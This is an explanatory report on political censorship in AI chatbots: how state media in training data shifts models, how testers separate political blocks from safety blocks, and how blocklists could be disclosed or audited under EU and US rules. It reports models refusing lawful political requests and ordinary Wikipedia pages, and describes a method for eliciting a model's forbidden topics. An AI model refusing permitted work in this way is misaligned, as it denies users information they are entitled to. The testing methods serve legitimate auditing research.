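The researchers further trained separate copies of Llama 2 on scripted news, on unscripted news from state-controlled media matched to the scripted news by topic and date, and on ordinary Chinese web pages. All three made the model more favorable to the government, but the scripted news had the strongest effect. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages answered that it is. The model trained on scripted news called China a democratic country.

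The pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the models tended to favor its government in the local language compared with English. This is only a correlation, and the researchers point out that nobody can compare a commercial model with an identical one that wasn't trained on state media. They also don't know how closely their experiment with Llama 2 resembles how companies train their models.

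This influence comes from earlier censorship, when officials decided what newspapers and websites could publish. It isn't political censorship of the chatbot, because nobody imposed a block on it. Even if OpenAI disclosed every blocklist and hidden instruction it has, they wouldn't explain why ChatGPT describes Xi Jinping more favorably in Chinese.

It also complicates the evidence about Chinese models, which probably learned from even more of this material. A model can learn from state newspapers to call a detention camp a training center, even if nobody pressured the company that built it. But those newspapers contain few, if any, examples of an AI assistant apologizing that it can't discuss a subject. The refusals that Pan and Xu counted and R1's tendency to skip its reasoning are therefore better evidence of deliberate censorship by the companies than Qwen's reframing is.

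## Telling a political block from a safety block by testing

Anyone can test a chatbot by sending it requests and comparing the answers. Enough requests can show that it blocks some political content, and often which names or subjects trigger the block. Showing why is much harder, because a company that worries about fake quotations and one that wants to please a president may both refuse the same request.

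### Matched prompts

The basic method is to send two prompts that differ in only one detail. Suppose Lantern, the imaginary chatbot, is popular in a country where Ann Vale is prime minister and Tom Moss leads the opposition. A tester asks ten times, each time in a new conversation, for a limerick mocking Vale for missing a budget vote, then does the same with Moss's name. The tester then varies the request:

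| Request | Refusals for Vale | Refusals for Moss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mocking limerick with the politician's name | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Mocking limerick with only the job title | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Limerick praising the politician by name | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Short biography | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The split in the top row is probably not due to chance. If the name made no difference, ten refusals among 20 requests would split at least this unevenly only about 2.3% of the time. In the other rows, Lantern usually wrote the limerick about "the prime minister", so the block seems to depend on Vale's name and not on the office. It also wrote Vale's biography every time, so the cause can't be a filter that simply rejects the word "Vale".

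This table has several possible explanations. Lantern's owner may be protecting the prime minister, as many people would conclude. Vale may have threatened to sue over a scandal Lantern invented, as Brian Hood did with ChatGPT. Or someone may have tried to kill Vale last year, and a classifier now associates the name with violence. A filter can also block pictures of a politician without having any political entries, as Stable Diffusion's did with harmless pictures of Trump in a swimsuit.

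*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* reports that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged a Wikipedia passage about Joe Biden's family, which described the car crash that killed his first wife and daughter. The tool flagged text for violence far more often than for any other reason. A tester who compared this passage with one about a politician whose family had suffered no such tragedy could easily have mistaken the difference in results for political bias.

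A single word can also make a model more likely to refuse, regardless of what the user wants. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) added an unrelated harmful word to the end of prompts that eight models had previously answered. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers used words such as "bomb", not names, but models might refuse more prompts about a politician called Slaughter than about one called Moss for the same reason.

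Comparing a model's answers about two real politicians can mislead, because the politicians always differ in more than their names. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), a study of the 2024 US election, found that Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku refused to estimate how favorably voters saw Kamala Harris but gave an estimate for Donald Trump. This apparent partisan bias may only mean that the model had less information about Harris, since Anthropic released it in March 2024, months before she became the candidate.

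### Changing only the place

Places are easier to match than politicians, partly because a tester can invent a place. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote 216 political requests in sets of three. Within a set, only the city names and the word for the government changed, placing the same activity in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional country. All the activities were lawful and nonviolent. Half the requests asked for help organizing people, such as for a petition, and the other half asked only for help expressing an opinion.

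The researchers sent the requests in English to four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and four American ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash). The table shows the share of requests each group refused. The last two columns are averages over all three settings.

| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Fictional country | Organizing | Opinion only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
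| Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 32.6% |
| American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |

This is very good evidence that the Chinese models treat politics in China differently, because neither general caution nor avoidance of place names would produce such a gap. In one example, Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers changed the city to a Chinese one, it recommended official channels instead.

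The American models showed the same sensitivity to China, but more narrowly. Judging by the percentages, they refused about 67 of 864 requests, and at least 64 of those were to organize something in China. That is consistent with trying to keep users out of trouble, since organizing is riskier than holding an opinion. The Chinese models also refused 42% of requests that criticized a government without organizing anyone, which is harder to explain as protecting the user.

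Even so, Liu and colleagues write that the experiment shows what the models react to, "but not why that sensitivity arose". A Chinese company might block these requests to comply with the law, an American company might have copied someone else's cautious training examples, and either company might have meant to protect people.

Liu and colleagues also compared refusals of 58 harmful political requests with refusals of 58 harmful non-political requests of similar severity. If the Chinese models were just stricter in general, their refusal rates should have exceeded those of the American models by about the same amount on both sets. The gap was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests, but this result is weak because 17 of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four produced a difference at least that large. The difference also disappeared when the researchers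 left out GPT-4o and Gemini. The test with changed place names was much more informative because it compared each model with itself.

### Repeats and dates

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one day and an answer the next, even if nobody has changed anything. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each. The runs differed in their random starting point and in temperature, a setting that controls how much the wording varies. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one kind of result, such as a refusal in one run and a full or partial answer in another.

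Even at a temperature of zero, which should remove nearly all the randomness, 5% to 12% of the requests got different results. Some of this variation came from the AI judge that labeled the answers. Larsen recommends one run per prompt at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones, or ten when a test mixes temperatures. People who use a chatbot's app usually can't see or set the temperature, so ten runs is a sensible minimum for them. The tested models were small and the requests were harmful, so the rates for political questions on a large service could be quite different.

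*Longitudinal Monitoring* shows how misleading a single run can be. Its authors regularly asked models to repeat Wikipedia pages, once per round. After GPT-4.1 began refusing more pages about abortion in September 2025, they sent four pages 100 times each:

| Page | Explicit refusals |
| --- | --- |
| History of abortion | 100 |
| Abortion | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | 75 |
| Skilled worker | 0 |

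The model had not refused "Anti-abortion movements" in any of the regular rounds. If the refusal rate for that page was already 75% during those rounds, a single run would have missed the block a quarter of the time. A tester who ran each page once might have concluded that GPT-4.1 blocked the history of abortion but not anti-abortion movements, and accused OpenAI of taking sides.

Providers also change their models and filters without telling anyone. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on one topic, Israel's global image, rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's refusals of Israel-related pages did not increase. Each topic had only about ten pages, so the rise may have involved just four pages. In early September, GPT-5 went from refusing none of the abortion pages to refusing two. That same week, Texas legislators passed a bill letting people sue distributors of abortion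 pills.

OpenAI announced no change to its rules on abortion, and the explanation in GPT-5's output was that the pages contained potentially dangerous medical details. The timing is suggestive, but with dozens of topics and a busy news cycle, some changes will coincide with a political event by chance. A test made on one day can't detect such changes, and two people who test different politicians a month apart may be comparing two versions of the filter.

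Testers also need to keep the wording and the described user the same across prompts. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that several models wrongly refused more often when the prompt didn't insist on an answer. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gave models a short biography of the user along with a political topic. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9% of these prompts overall, but 72% of those about abortion and 4.5% of those about Gaza. Two Llama models' refusal rates also varied with the race and ideology in the biography. A tester who has told a chatbot about their politics may therefore get different results than someone who hasn't, even if both send the same limerick request.

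### Hard and soft censorship

The form of a refusal can help show whether a block comes from a separate filter or from the model's training. Noels and colleagues count errors, fixed messages and composed refusals separately, and treat a message as fixed if it appears word for word in reply to many different questions. They assume that errors and fixed messages come from a filter, and composed refusals from training. This is reasonable for errors, but a fixed message is weaker evidence of a filter because a model can learn to repeat itself. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 refusals in which GPT-4o gave no explanation, and found that 72% were identical. Someone who saw that repetition might wrongly conclude that the message came from a filter.

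Noels and colleagues applied this scheme to 14 models from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel. They asked each model about 2,371 political figures ("Tell me about ...") in whichever of the six official UN languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish) it supported. Of the 156,486 responses, 3.3% were refusals. Another 8.8% described the wrong person or were otherwise unreliable, and the researchers excluded those.

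The average refusal rate was low, but the refusals clustered. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, the former US president's son, YandexGPT replied only that many websites had information on the subject. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others.

Gemini was the exception among American models. With Google's default safety filters on, it refused more than any other Western model, most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. Many of these refusals came back as errors, so a filter probably caused them. The four adjustable categories in Google's filters don't include politics, and "Tell me about" a politician is a harmless request, so the published categories don't explain the pattern well. The study can't show exactly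 what the filters added, because it tested one version of Gemini with the filters off and a different version with them on.

Some of these refusals were not political blocks. The researchers also counted a response as a refusal when a model said it did not know the person, which may have been true. They acknowledge that intent is often impossible to assess, and they use "censorship" whether or not anyone intended it. Their counts are therefore useful for finding places to investigate, but not for accusing a company.

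Soft censorship, the omission of important facts, is harder to measure because someone has to decide what a complete answer would contain. Noels and colleagues used the other models' answers as the standard. An AI judge checked whether each description credited or blamed the person in connection with human rights, the UN's development goals or international crimes. If descriptions from at least 80% of the models blamed a politician for war crimes, for example, a description that left out that accusation counted as soft censorship.

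By this measure, GPT-4o left out the accusation for 9% of the 310 figures from "other developed countries" whom most models accused of a crime. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused questions about Chinese figures but often left things out, so counting only refusals would have made it look fairly open.

Most of the models were Western, so the 80% rule's standard is roughly what Western models mention. If they all left out the same fact, the rule would not detect the omission. The figures for China are also based on little agreement, since the models agreed on an accusation for only nine of 57 people. Answer length affects the results too, because Claude's answers were about a third as long as DeepSeek's and had less room for accusations against anyone.

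Liu and colleagues had the same problem when they repeated their experiment in Chinese. The Chinese models' extra refusals for requests set in China fell from 62 percentage points in English to about 20 in Chinese, partly because the models deflected more often, for instance by sending users to official channels or giving heavily qualified help. Deflections made up 23% of the political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English.

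Low refusal rates can also hide unequal treatment. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 7% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%, but DeepSeek scored 82% for even-handedness and Gemini 91%.

### Searching for topics nobody thought to ask about

All these tests start with a list of subjects the researchers chose. If Lantern blocks a local journalist's name, a study of 2,371 world-famous politicians will miss it.

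*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes refusal discovery, the task of finding a model's forbidden topics without knowing them in advance. The researchers' program gets the model to propose sensitive topics and uses embeddings to remove near-duplicates. It then tests each topic with six requests and counts it as forbidden if at least half of them fail. Each forbidden topic becomes a starting point for new proposals. On Lantern, "strike" might lead to "general strike", and then to a union leader's name.

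The researchers first tried this on Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose developers published the data they used to teach it to refuse. From that data, the researchers had a list of 36 topics to check the results against. According to the abstract, the program found 31 within 1,000 prompts, but the results table adds up to 30. Most of the six it missed were harmless requests that treat the model like a person, such as asking it to share a dream.

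Asking Tulu directly for its forbidden topics worked nearly as well, finding 28 of the 36 with fewer prompts. Both methods found all 16 of the standard safety topics, such as misinformation and privacy, that almost any model would list.

The more elaborate method did much better on a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 70 billion parameters. Direct questions produced only a list of ordinary safety topics. The program found that the model also refused to discuss Chinese political topics, including Taiwan, Tibet, human rights, protests and China's political system. A tester relying on direct questions alone would have concluded that the model had only safety blocks.

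Perplexity had released R1-1776, a retrained version of this model, and described it as free of Chinese censorship. At full precision, it refused none of the Chinese political topics. Rager and colleagues also ran a compressed version, which stores each number in eight bits to save memory. But that version refused ten groups of topics and wouldn't explain what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had been serving the compressed version to customers. Perplexity had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025.

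Perplexity did not intend this block, since it made R1-1776 to remove Chinese censorship. The censorship had survived in the weights, and a routine step to save money brought it back. Perplexity missed it because it had tested a different version from the one its customers used.

The method is of limited use for secret blocklists because it needs control over how the model's answer begins, which most commercial services don't allow. It also relies on the model to propose the topics. A model may have learned in training that Tiananmen is sensitive, but it can't access a separate list on the provider's server. The program would therefore have been very unlikely to propose "David Mayer" when testing ChatGPT. A tester who sends a closed service hundreds of requests on forbidden subjects may also lose the account, a risk DALL·E 2's users also faced.

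Rager and colleagues also note that their method can't show where a refusal came from. The developer may have trained the model to avoid the topic, or the model may have generalized from training on something else.

### Taking the politics out

Another approach is to remove the political content from prompts and see whether the model stops refusing them. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) collected 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. Half came from tweets that X had removed or governments had wanted removed, and half from questions that are sensitive in China, adapted to other countries. An AI model then extracted the topics of each prompt and put them into a standard question that began "Can you answer questions about".

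| Model | Original prompt refused | Rewritten prompt refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 26.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 25.8% | 11.8% |
| OLMo 7B | 21.0% | 2.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5% | 7.0% |

The researchers treat refusals of the rewritten prompts as censorship, and conclude that DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.1 actively censor.

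The rewriting weakens the test because it removes the task and keeps the political subject. One original prompt asked for a plan for American protesters to regroup if the police arrest their leaders. The rewritten version might ask whether the model can answer questions about protests and arrests. A model that answers the question but won't write the plan may have a safety rule against helping people evade the police, a political rule against helping protesters, or both. A better test would keep the task and change the subject, for example by asking for a plan for a hiking club to regroup if its guides get lost.

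Liu and colleagues ran a similar test. Asking the Chinese models for help with organizing instead of with an opinion raised their refusal rate by 27 percentage points on political subjects, but by only 8 points on other subjects.

Yadav and colleagues also interpret the same result in two ways. In their introduction, they treat a fall in refusals after the rewrite as a sign of political censorship. In their discussion, they suggest that Llama 3.3 70B and OLMo, whose refusals fell by the largest proportion, may censor little, and they count the refusals that remain as censorship. If both readings were right, any model that refused at all would count as censoring, whether or not its refusals fell after the rewrite.

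The figure for Llama 3.1 8B is especially unreliable and is weak evidence that the model actively censors. On the rewritten prompts, 87% of its responses were irrelevant, nonsensical or a repetition of the question, and the researchers excluded these from the calculation. This raised its rate of full refusal from 3.45% of all the prompts to 26.7% of those that remained.

The researchers also tried removing the idea of politics from two models without changing the prompts. They altered the models' internal numbers until a simple program could no longer distinguish political prompts from prompts about other taboo subjects. Llama 3.1 8B's refusals fell from 63% to 15%, and OLMo's from 21% to 9%. This design is better because the task stays the same, and the result suggests that Llama was reacting to the political content. But the change may have damaged more than the idea of politics, since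 the same treatment made a third model, the safety classifier LlamaGuard 3, stop working. The method also requires access to a model's weights, so outsiders can't try it on ChatGPT.

### When the safety rule is about politics

A rule can be both a political block and a safety block, although the title of Yadav and colleagues' paper, *Safety for Whom?* (2026), implies that it must be one or the other. The paper describes a policy under which a model refuses political manipulation, propaganda and targeted persuasion but answers other political questions. A refusal under that policy is a political block meant to protect voters.

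Testing can still show whether a company follows the rule it announces. Suppose Lantern's owner explains the missing limericks by citing a ban on election propaganda. A tester could ask for attack ads and neutral biographies for Vale, Moss and the leaders of three smaller parties. If Lantern refused all the ads and wrote all the biographies, the results would support the owner's explanation. If it refused only the ads against Vale, the ban couldn't account for the results, and the company should give its users a better explanation.

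It might have one, such as a classifier that learned the wrong pattern from the attack on Vale. But the refusals would look the same if the company had found the mistake and left it in place to please the prime minister's office. Someone would need the company's emails, or an employee willing to talk, to find out whether that happened.

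## Inspection without publication, and legal duties to disclose

A provider can let outsiders check its blocklist for political entries without publishing the whole list. It could describe the entries, explain each block, answer questions about individual words, publish all but the explicit terms, or let an auditor read the full list in confidence. European law and US federal contracts now require AI companies to disclose some information about how they restrict content, but neither requires them to publish their blocklists.

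### Partial disclosure

Suppose Lantern, the imaginary chatbot, has 240 blocked entries, 42 of them under "election deception". Its owner could publish a more detailed breakdown of those 42:

| Subcategory | Entries |
| --- | --- |
| False voting information | 26 |
| Faked arrests and confessions | 11 |
| Strikes and protests | 3 |
| Names of politicians | 2 |

Readers would learn that Lantern blocks something about strikes and the names of two politicians, while someone planning a fake polling notice would learn almost nothing useful. The weakness is that the owner sorts the entries, so it could file "general strike" under false voting information and the table would look harmless. Meta refused to publish even entry counts for its list of dangerous organizations because people might misinterpret them. A one-sentence description of each subcategory would address most of that concern.

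Giving a reason for each block is fair to the user and also produces evidence. If Lantern cited "rule 14, strikes and protests" whenever it applied that rule, users could compare messages, as they did with the names ChatGPT would not write, though they would find only the entries that somebody had typed. More exact reasons make the filter easier to evade. Midjourney quoted the banned phrase, so users knew what to replace. With only a rule number, they would have to guess which word in a long prompt was responsible. The filter itself would have to record the reason, because a model that explains its own refusal may make one up.

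One DALL·E 2 user asked OpenAI for a query tool, which would let a local journalist check whether their own name is blocked. But a limit of 20 lookups a day per account wouldn't protect the list for long, because 500 accounts could test the 10,000 most common English words in a day.

A better tool would let people run unlimited checks on a published political vocabulary, such as the names of candidates, parties and journalists and the usual words for protests and elections, but not on sexual terms or code words. Critics could check every candidate in an election within minutes. People would argue about what belonged in the vocabulary, and new slogans would be missing at first. The tool would need to run the filter instead of just searching the list, since Lantern might block "walkout" for being close to "general strike" even if "walkout" isn't listed. If the owner rigged the results, testers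 could catch it by typing the same words into the chatbot.

Of the options, publishing the list with only the explicit entries masked would reveal the most about political blocking. Readers would see "general strike" in full, while a slur would appear as its first letter and a row of dashes. This option would also make evasion easiest, because every unmasked entry would show people what to reword. The masks could still hide a political entry, since a reader can't tell whether "r------" is a slur or "recount". Replacing the masked words with hashes would let readers check this with a dictionary attack, but the attack would expose the slurs too, so someone would still have to inspect the masked entries.

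### Confidential inspection

An auditor who agrees to keep the list secret can read every entry, including the code words and private names. The public sees only the conclusions, so there is little risk of helping people evade the blocks or exposing those names unless someone leaks the list.

An auditor can also see things that no published list contains. At Lantern, these might include the blocking threshold, the date someone added "recount", and the email explaining why. An email from the governor's office asking for the change would come close to proving a motive. The auditor would also need to read the model's hidden instructions and the guidelines for people who rate its answers, because a company can put political limits there instead.

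Users still have to trust the auditor. An auditor whom Lantern chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, and a finding of "no political censorship" means little if the auditor doesn't explain what would have counted as censorship. A useful report might state, without quoting any entries, that five of the 240 concern protests or politicians, that the company added those five in May, and that the auditor found no government request.

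Lantern could also pass an audit on Monday and add the opposition leader to its list on Tuesday. To make such changes visible, the owner could add a long random number to the list file and publish a hash of the whole file. The random number would prevent outsiders from guessing the list and checking their guess against the hash. The auditor would confirm that the hash matched the list they had read, and any later change to the list would change the hash. For a list that changes every week, the auditor could review the log of changes every few months.

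This works best for software on a user's own device, where people can check that the file matches the published hash. On a server, Lantern could publish the hash of one list and use another, so the auditor would have to inspect the running service as well.

A government regulator can demand the list without the company's consent and doesn't depend on the company for fees. But it may have its own views on what the list should contain. Chinese regulators, for example, read companies' keyword lists to make sure the lists block enough.

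### Apple's plan to scan photos

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones in the United States would check photos for known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. The phone would turn each photo into a perceptual hash, a code that usually stays the same when someone resizes or slightly edits a picture. It would then compare the hash with a hidden set of hashes from child safety organizations.

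Apple's design used cryptography to hide the set from the phone's owner and to prevent Apple from seeing photos that didn't match it. Once an account had about 30 matches, Apple could see reduced copies of the matching photos, and an employee would check them before reporting the user.

Critics objected that a government could have a political picture, such as the Tank Man photograph from Tiananmen Square, added to the set. The phone's owner would see only scrambled numbers. Apple answered that it would refuse such demands and would include only hashes supplied by organizations in at least two countries. It also planned to publish a hash of the whole encrypted set, so users could check that their phones had the same set as everyone else's. Publishing that hash would have made it hard for Apple to give dissidents a different set, but would not have made it hard to include the Tiananmen photograph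 in everyone's set.

Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. It later explained that scanning for one kind of content could lead to searches for other kinds, which was close to what its critics had argued.

### Proofs about a hidden list

After Apple's announcement, Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, designed ways for the public to check such a system without seeing the hidden set. *public-verification* (2021), a code project from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), applies their methods to Apple's design.

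They describe three kinds of check. In the first, outside groups approve the hidden set, and users can verify that the company is using the approved version. In the second, the company proves to anyone who asks that a particular lawful picture isn't in the set. The third ensures that users eventually learn about false matches on their own pictures.

The proof that something is absent may sound impossible without revealing the rest of the list, but a small example with words shows how it can work. Suppose a hash function turns "naked" into 2, "gore" into 3 and "general strike" into 13. The provider chooses a secret exponent, in this case 3, and raises each blocked entry to that power. It then divides by 23 and publishes only the remainder:

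| Term | Hash | Hash cubed | Remainder after dividing by 23 | Published? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "naked" | 2 | 8 | 8 | Yes |
| "gore" | 3 | 27 | 4 | Yes |
| "general strike" | 13 | 2,197 | 12 | No |

When a user asks about "general strike", the provider returns 12, which isn't among the published numbers. The provider also has to prove that it used the same exponent as for the list, since otherwise it could return any number. It can do this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it, in this case the exponent. In this arithmetic, two different hashes can't produce the same remainder, so the user knows that "general strike" isn't listed.

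Anyone could find the exponent here by trying a few numbers, but a real system uses numbers far too large for that. The user also can't run a dictionary attack alone, because the provider has to answer for each new word. The provider could refuse to answer, but refusing to give a proof for "general strike" would reveal almost as much as admitting that the term is on the list.

This would have been a good answer to part of the criticism of Apple, because the company could have proved that the famous Tiananmen photograph was not in the set. But the proof would not have covered another photographer's picture of the same scene, which would have had a different hash. Such proofs also depend on someone thinking to ask for them. Nobody would have requested one about "David Mayer" before discovering that ChatGPT couldn't write the name.

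Approval by outside groups covers the whole set, but users have to trust those groups to examine it honestly. Very few organizations can legally hold child abuse images, so the public would have little choice about whom to trust. A list of words is easier to certify, because a press freedom group and a child safety group could both read Lantern's 240 entries, and a user could insist on approval from both.

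Even honest groups could miss a political entry in a set of image hashes. Apple used a neural network to compute its perceptual hash, and within weeks of the announcement researchers had made unrelated pictures that shared a hash. An attacker might alter an abuse image until its hash matched that of a protest photograph. The groups would see only an abuse image and approve it, and the system would flag the protest photograph. A proof of absence for that photograph would fail and expose the problem, but only if someone asked for one. Scheffler and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone can't settle whether people should trust the set.

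These proofs don't work for a learned classifier, because it can block "general strike" without storing the phrase. A provider could prove cryptographically that a particular classifier gave a particular prompt a low score. But the proof would cover only that prompt, and changing one word could raise the score above the threshold.

An auditor can still estimate how often a classifier blocks political prompts. If it blocks none of 1,000 randomly chosen ones, the auditor can be 95% confident that it blocks fewer than about 0.3% of them. That would rule out a broad ban on political subjects, but not a block on a local journalist whose name appears in one prompt in a million.

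### European law

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's main law on how online services handle content. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission announced that ChatGPT now counts as a "very large online search engine", a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the service's risks, including those to fundamental rights and elections. It has until January 2027 to comply, so these extra duties do not yet apply.

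It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT they will cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations don't involve a web search. The Commission has not designated the chat function separately, though Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that it may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess anyway. If it doesn't, OpenAI could argue that it need not account for a filter that acts only on ordinary chat.

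Where it applies, the DSA can require a company to disclose its blocklist, but only in confidence. OpenAI will have to give independent auditors the data they need, and the Commission can order a company to provide access to its databases and algorithms. Neither provision requires the company to publish the list, and the company can remove confidential information from the audit reports it makes public.

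Researchers who pass a vetting process can also request data to study risks to society. Vermeulen and Lemoine give the example of AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, which is using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. Vetted researchers could similarly ask OpenAI which politicians' names its filter contains. The company could object that disclosure would expose trade secrets or weaken its security by making the filter easier to evade, but it would have to propose another way to provide the information. Other researchers have a right only to publicly accessible data, which does not include a hidden list.

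The DSA also requires services that store users' content to give a reason when they remove a user's post. This rule does not apply to search engines, and refusing to generate text is not the same as removing a post.

The EU's AI Act is less likely to require disclosure of the list. Since August 2025, companies releasing new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to businesses that build on those models. The documentation includes the acceptable use policy and the main design choices, but the Act does not mention blocklists. These duties also concern the model, while the filter that blocked Brian Hood's name was part of the ChatGPT product.

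A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 helps companies show that they comply with the Act. One chapter provides a form for the documentation. Under another, the makers of the most powerful models are asked to describe their safeguards, including filters, against severe dangers such as biological weapons. Companies would not normally disclose a hidden list of politicians under either chapter. Wan and colleagues found that companies that signed the code were slightly more transparent than those that didn't, mainly about how people use their models and under what policies.

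European regulators could also push companies towards more political blocking. The DSA requires large services to reduce risks to elections, and a cautious company might decide that refusing more questions about candidates is the easiest way to show progress. The company must also protect freedom of expression, which gives it a reason to avoid this, but a regulator may notice a viral election hoax sooner than a chatbot's refusal to answer.

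### The US order on "woke AI"

The main US rules apply only to AI that the federal government buys. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed that July, requires agencies to buy language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build "partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find them. Companies can meet the order's transparency requirement by disclosing hidden instructions, specifications or test results. In principle, this gives a company with a political blocklist a reason to reveal it.

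In December 2025, the director of the White House budget office issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It requires agencies to ask vendors for an acceptable use policy; a summary document about the model, system or data; guidance for users; and a way to report biased answers. None of these would normally include a blocklist.

An agency that wants more can ask for the model's hidden instructions, the results of political bias tests, and "the type of outputs restricted via content moderation and safety filters." The last comes closest to covering the blocklist, but Lantern's owner could answer it with just the words "election deception." Vought also tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data where practicable, and a company could argue that its blocklist qualifies. An agency might still insist on seeing the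 entries, but the memo doesn't require it to, or require anyone to publish the answers.

Another optional question covers changes a company made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government. The answers could reveal Chinese or Emirati political limits in a product sold to an American agency. The memo has no matching question about changes made at the US federal government's request.

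Trump's order also shows that a government can demand disclosure and political changes at the same time. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) an ideological dogma and says DEI includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Suppose a health agency's chatbot explains research on unconscious bias among doctors. An official might treat the answer as a violation, and if the agency cancelled the contract because the vendor hadn't fixed the problem, the vendor would have to pay for shutting the system down. The vendor's cheapest solution would be to make the chatbot avoid the subject, so a rule against political bias would have led to a political block.

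The order cites a model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. If that account is accurate, critics of hidden filters should want such unequal treatment exposed. The order's defenders can also point out that any customer may choose what to buy, and that the order itself urges caution about regulating private AI. But the federal government is an unusually large customer, and a company may prefer changing its main model to maintaining a separate one for officials.

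The pressure from contract terms can change quickly. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for many agencies, proposed a clause that named DEI as an example of prohibited dogma. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the June draft dropped the reference to DEI but made the proposed obligation stricter by requiring contractors to "ensure" compliance instead of making commercial efforts to comply. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported objections from companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia.

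The final clause took effect on October 19, 2026. It covers chatbots and other products in which a language model is an important feature and handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. GSA removed most of the wording about unbiased AI and the ban on partisan judgments, according to Will's (2026) *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors now have to make "reasonable efforts" to build models that answer factual questions accurately and objectively.

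However, the government kept the right to run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and to suspend a model at any time. These tests could uncover a political block without anyone reading the list, but they also give officials wide discretion over what counts as ideological. Contractors must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias or weakens safeguards. Lantern's owner might therefore have to report adding "recount" to its list as an increase in bias, and later removing it as a weakened safeguard.

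Other agencies may use stricter terms. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon issued its own contract templates on October 20. The templates are based on Trump's original principles, and the official who issued them called compliance with the White House's directives mandatory. Vought's memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

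Disclosure to a government would be safer if the officials who read the list had no power over its contents. Companies could also publish every government request to add or remove an entry, including requests from their own government.

### Voluntary disclosure

Some companies publish the hidden instructions for their chatbots. Anthropic has done so for its Claude apps since 2024, and xAI began in 2025 after the trouble with Grok. These documents can reveal a political instruction, but not the entries in a separate filter.

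OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, is more ambitious. It sets out how the company wants its models to behave, including on politics, where they should be objective by default and willing to discuss controversial subjects. This gives testers a standard to hold OpenAI to. For example, they could ask whether GPT-5.2 met that standard when it refused about a quarter of the Oversight Board's requests for critical flyers and limericks. But the Spec describes intended behavior and does not list ChatGPT's filters, such as the one that stopped it from writing "Jonathan Zittrain".

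The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best available comparison of what companies disclose. Its latest edition, from December 2025, has four indicators on rules for the model's behavior and five on acceptable use. Wan and colleagues give these scores:

| Company | Model behavior | Acceptable use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 100% | 100% |
| IBM | 100% | 80% |
| Google | 75% | 80% |
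| OpenAI | 75% | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 75% | 60% |
| xAI | 75% | 60% |
| Midjourney | 25% | 60% |

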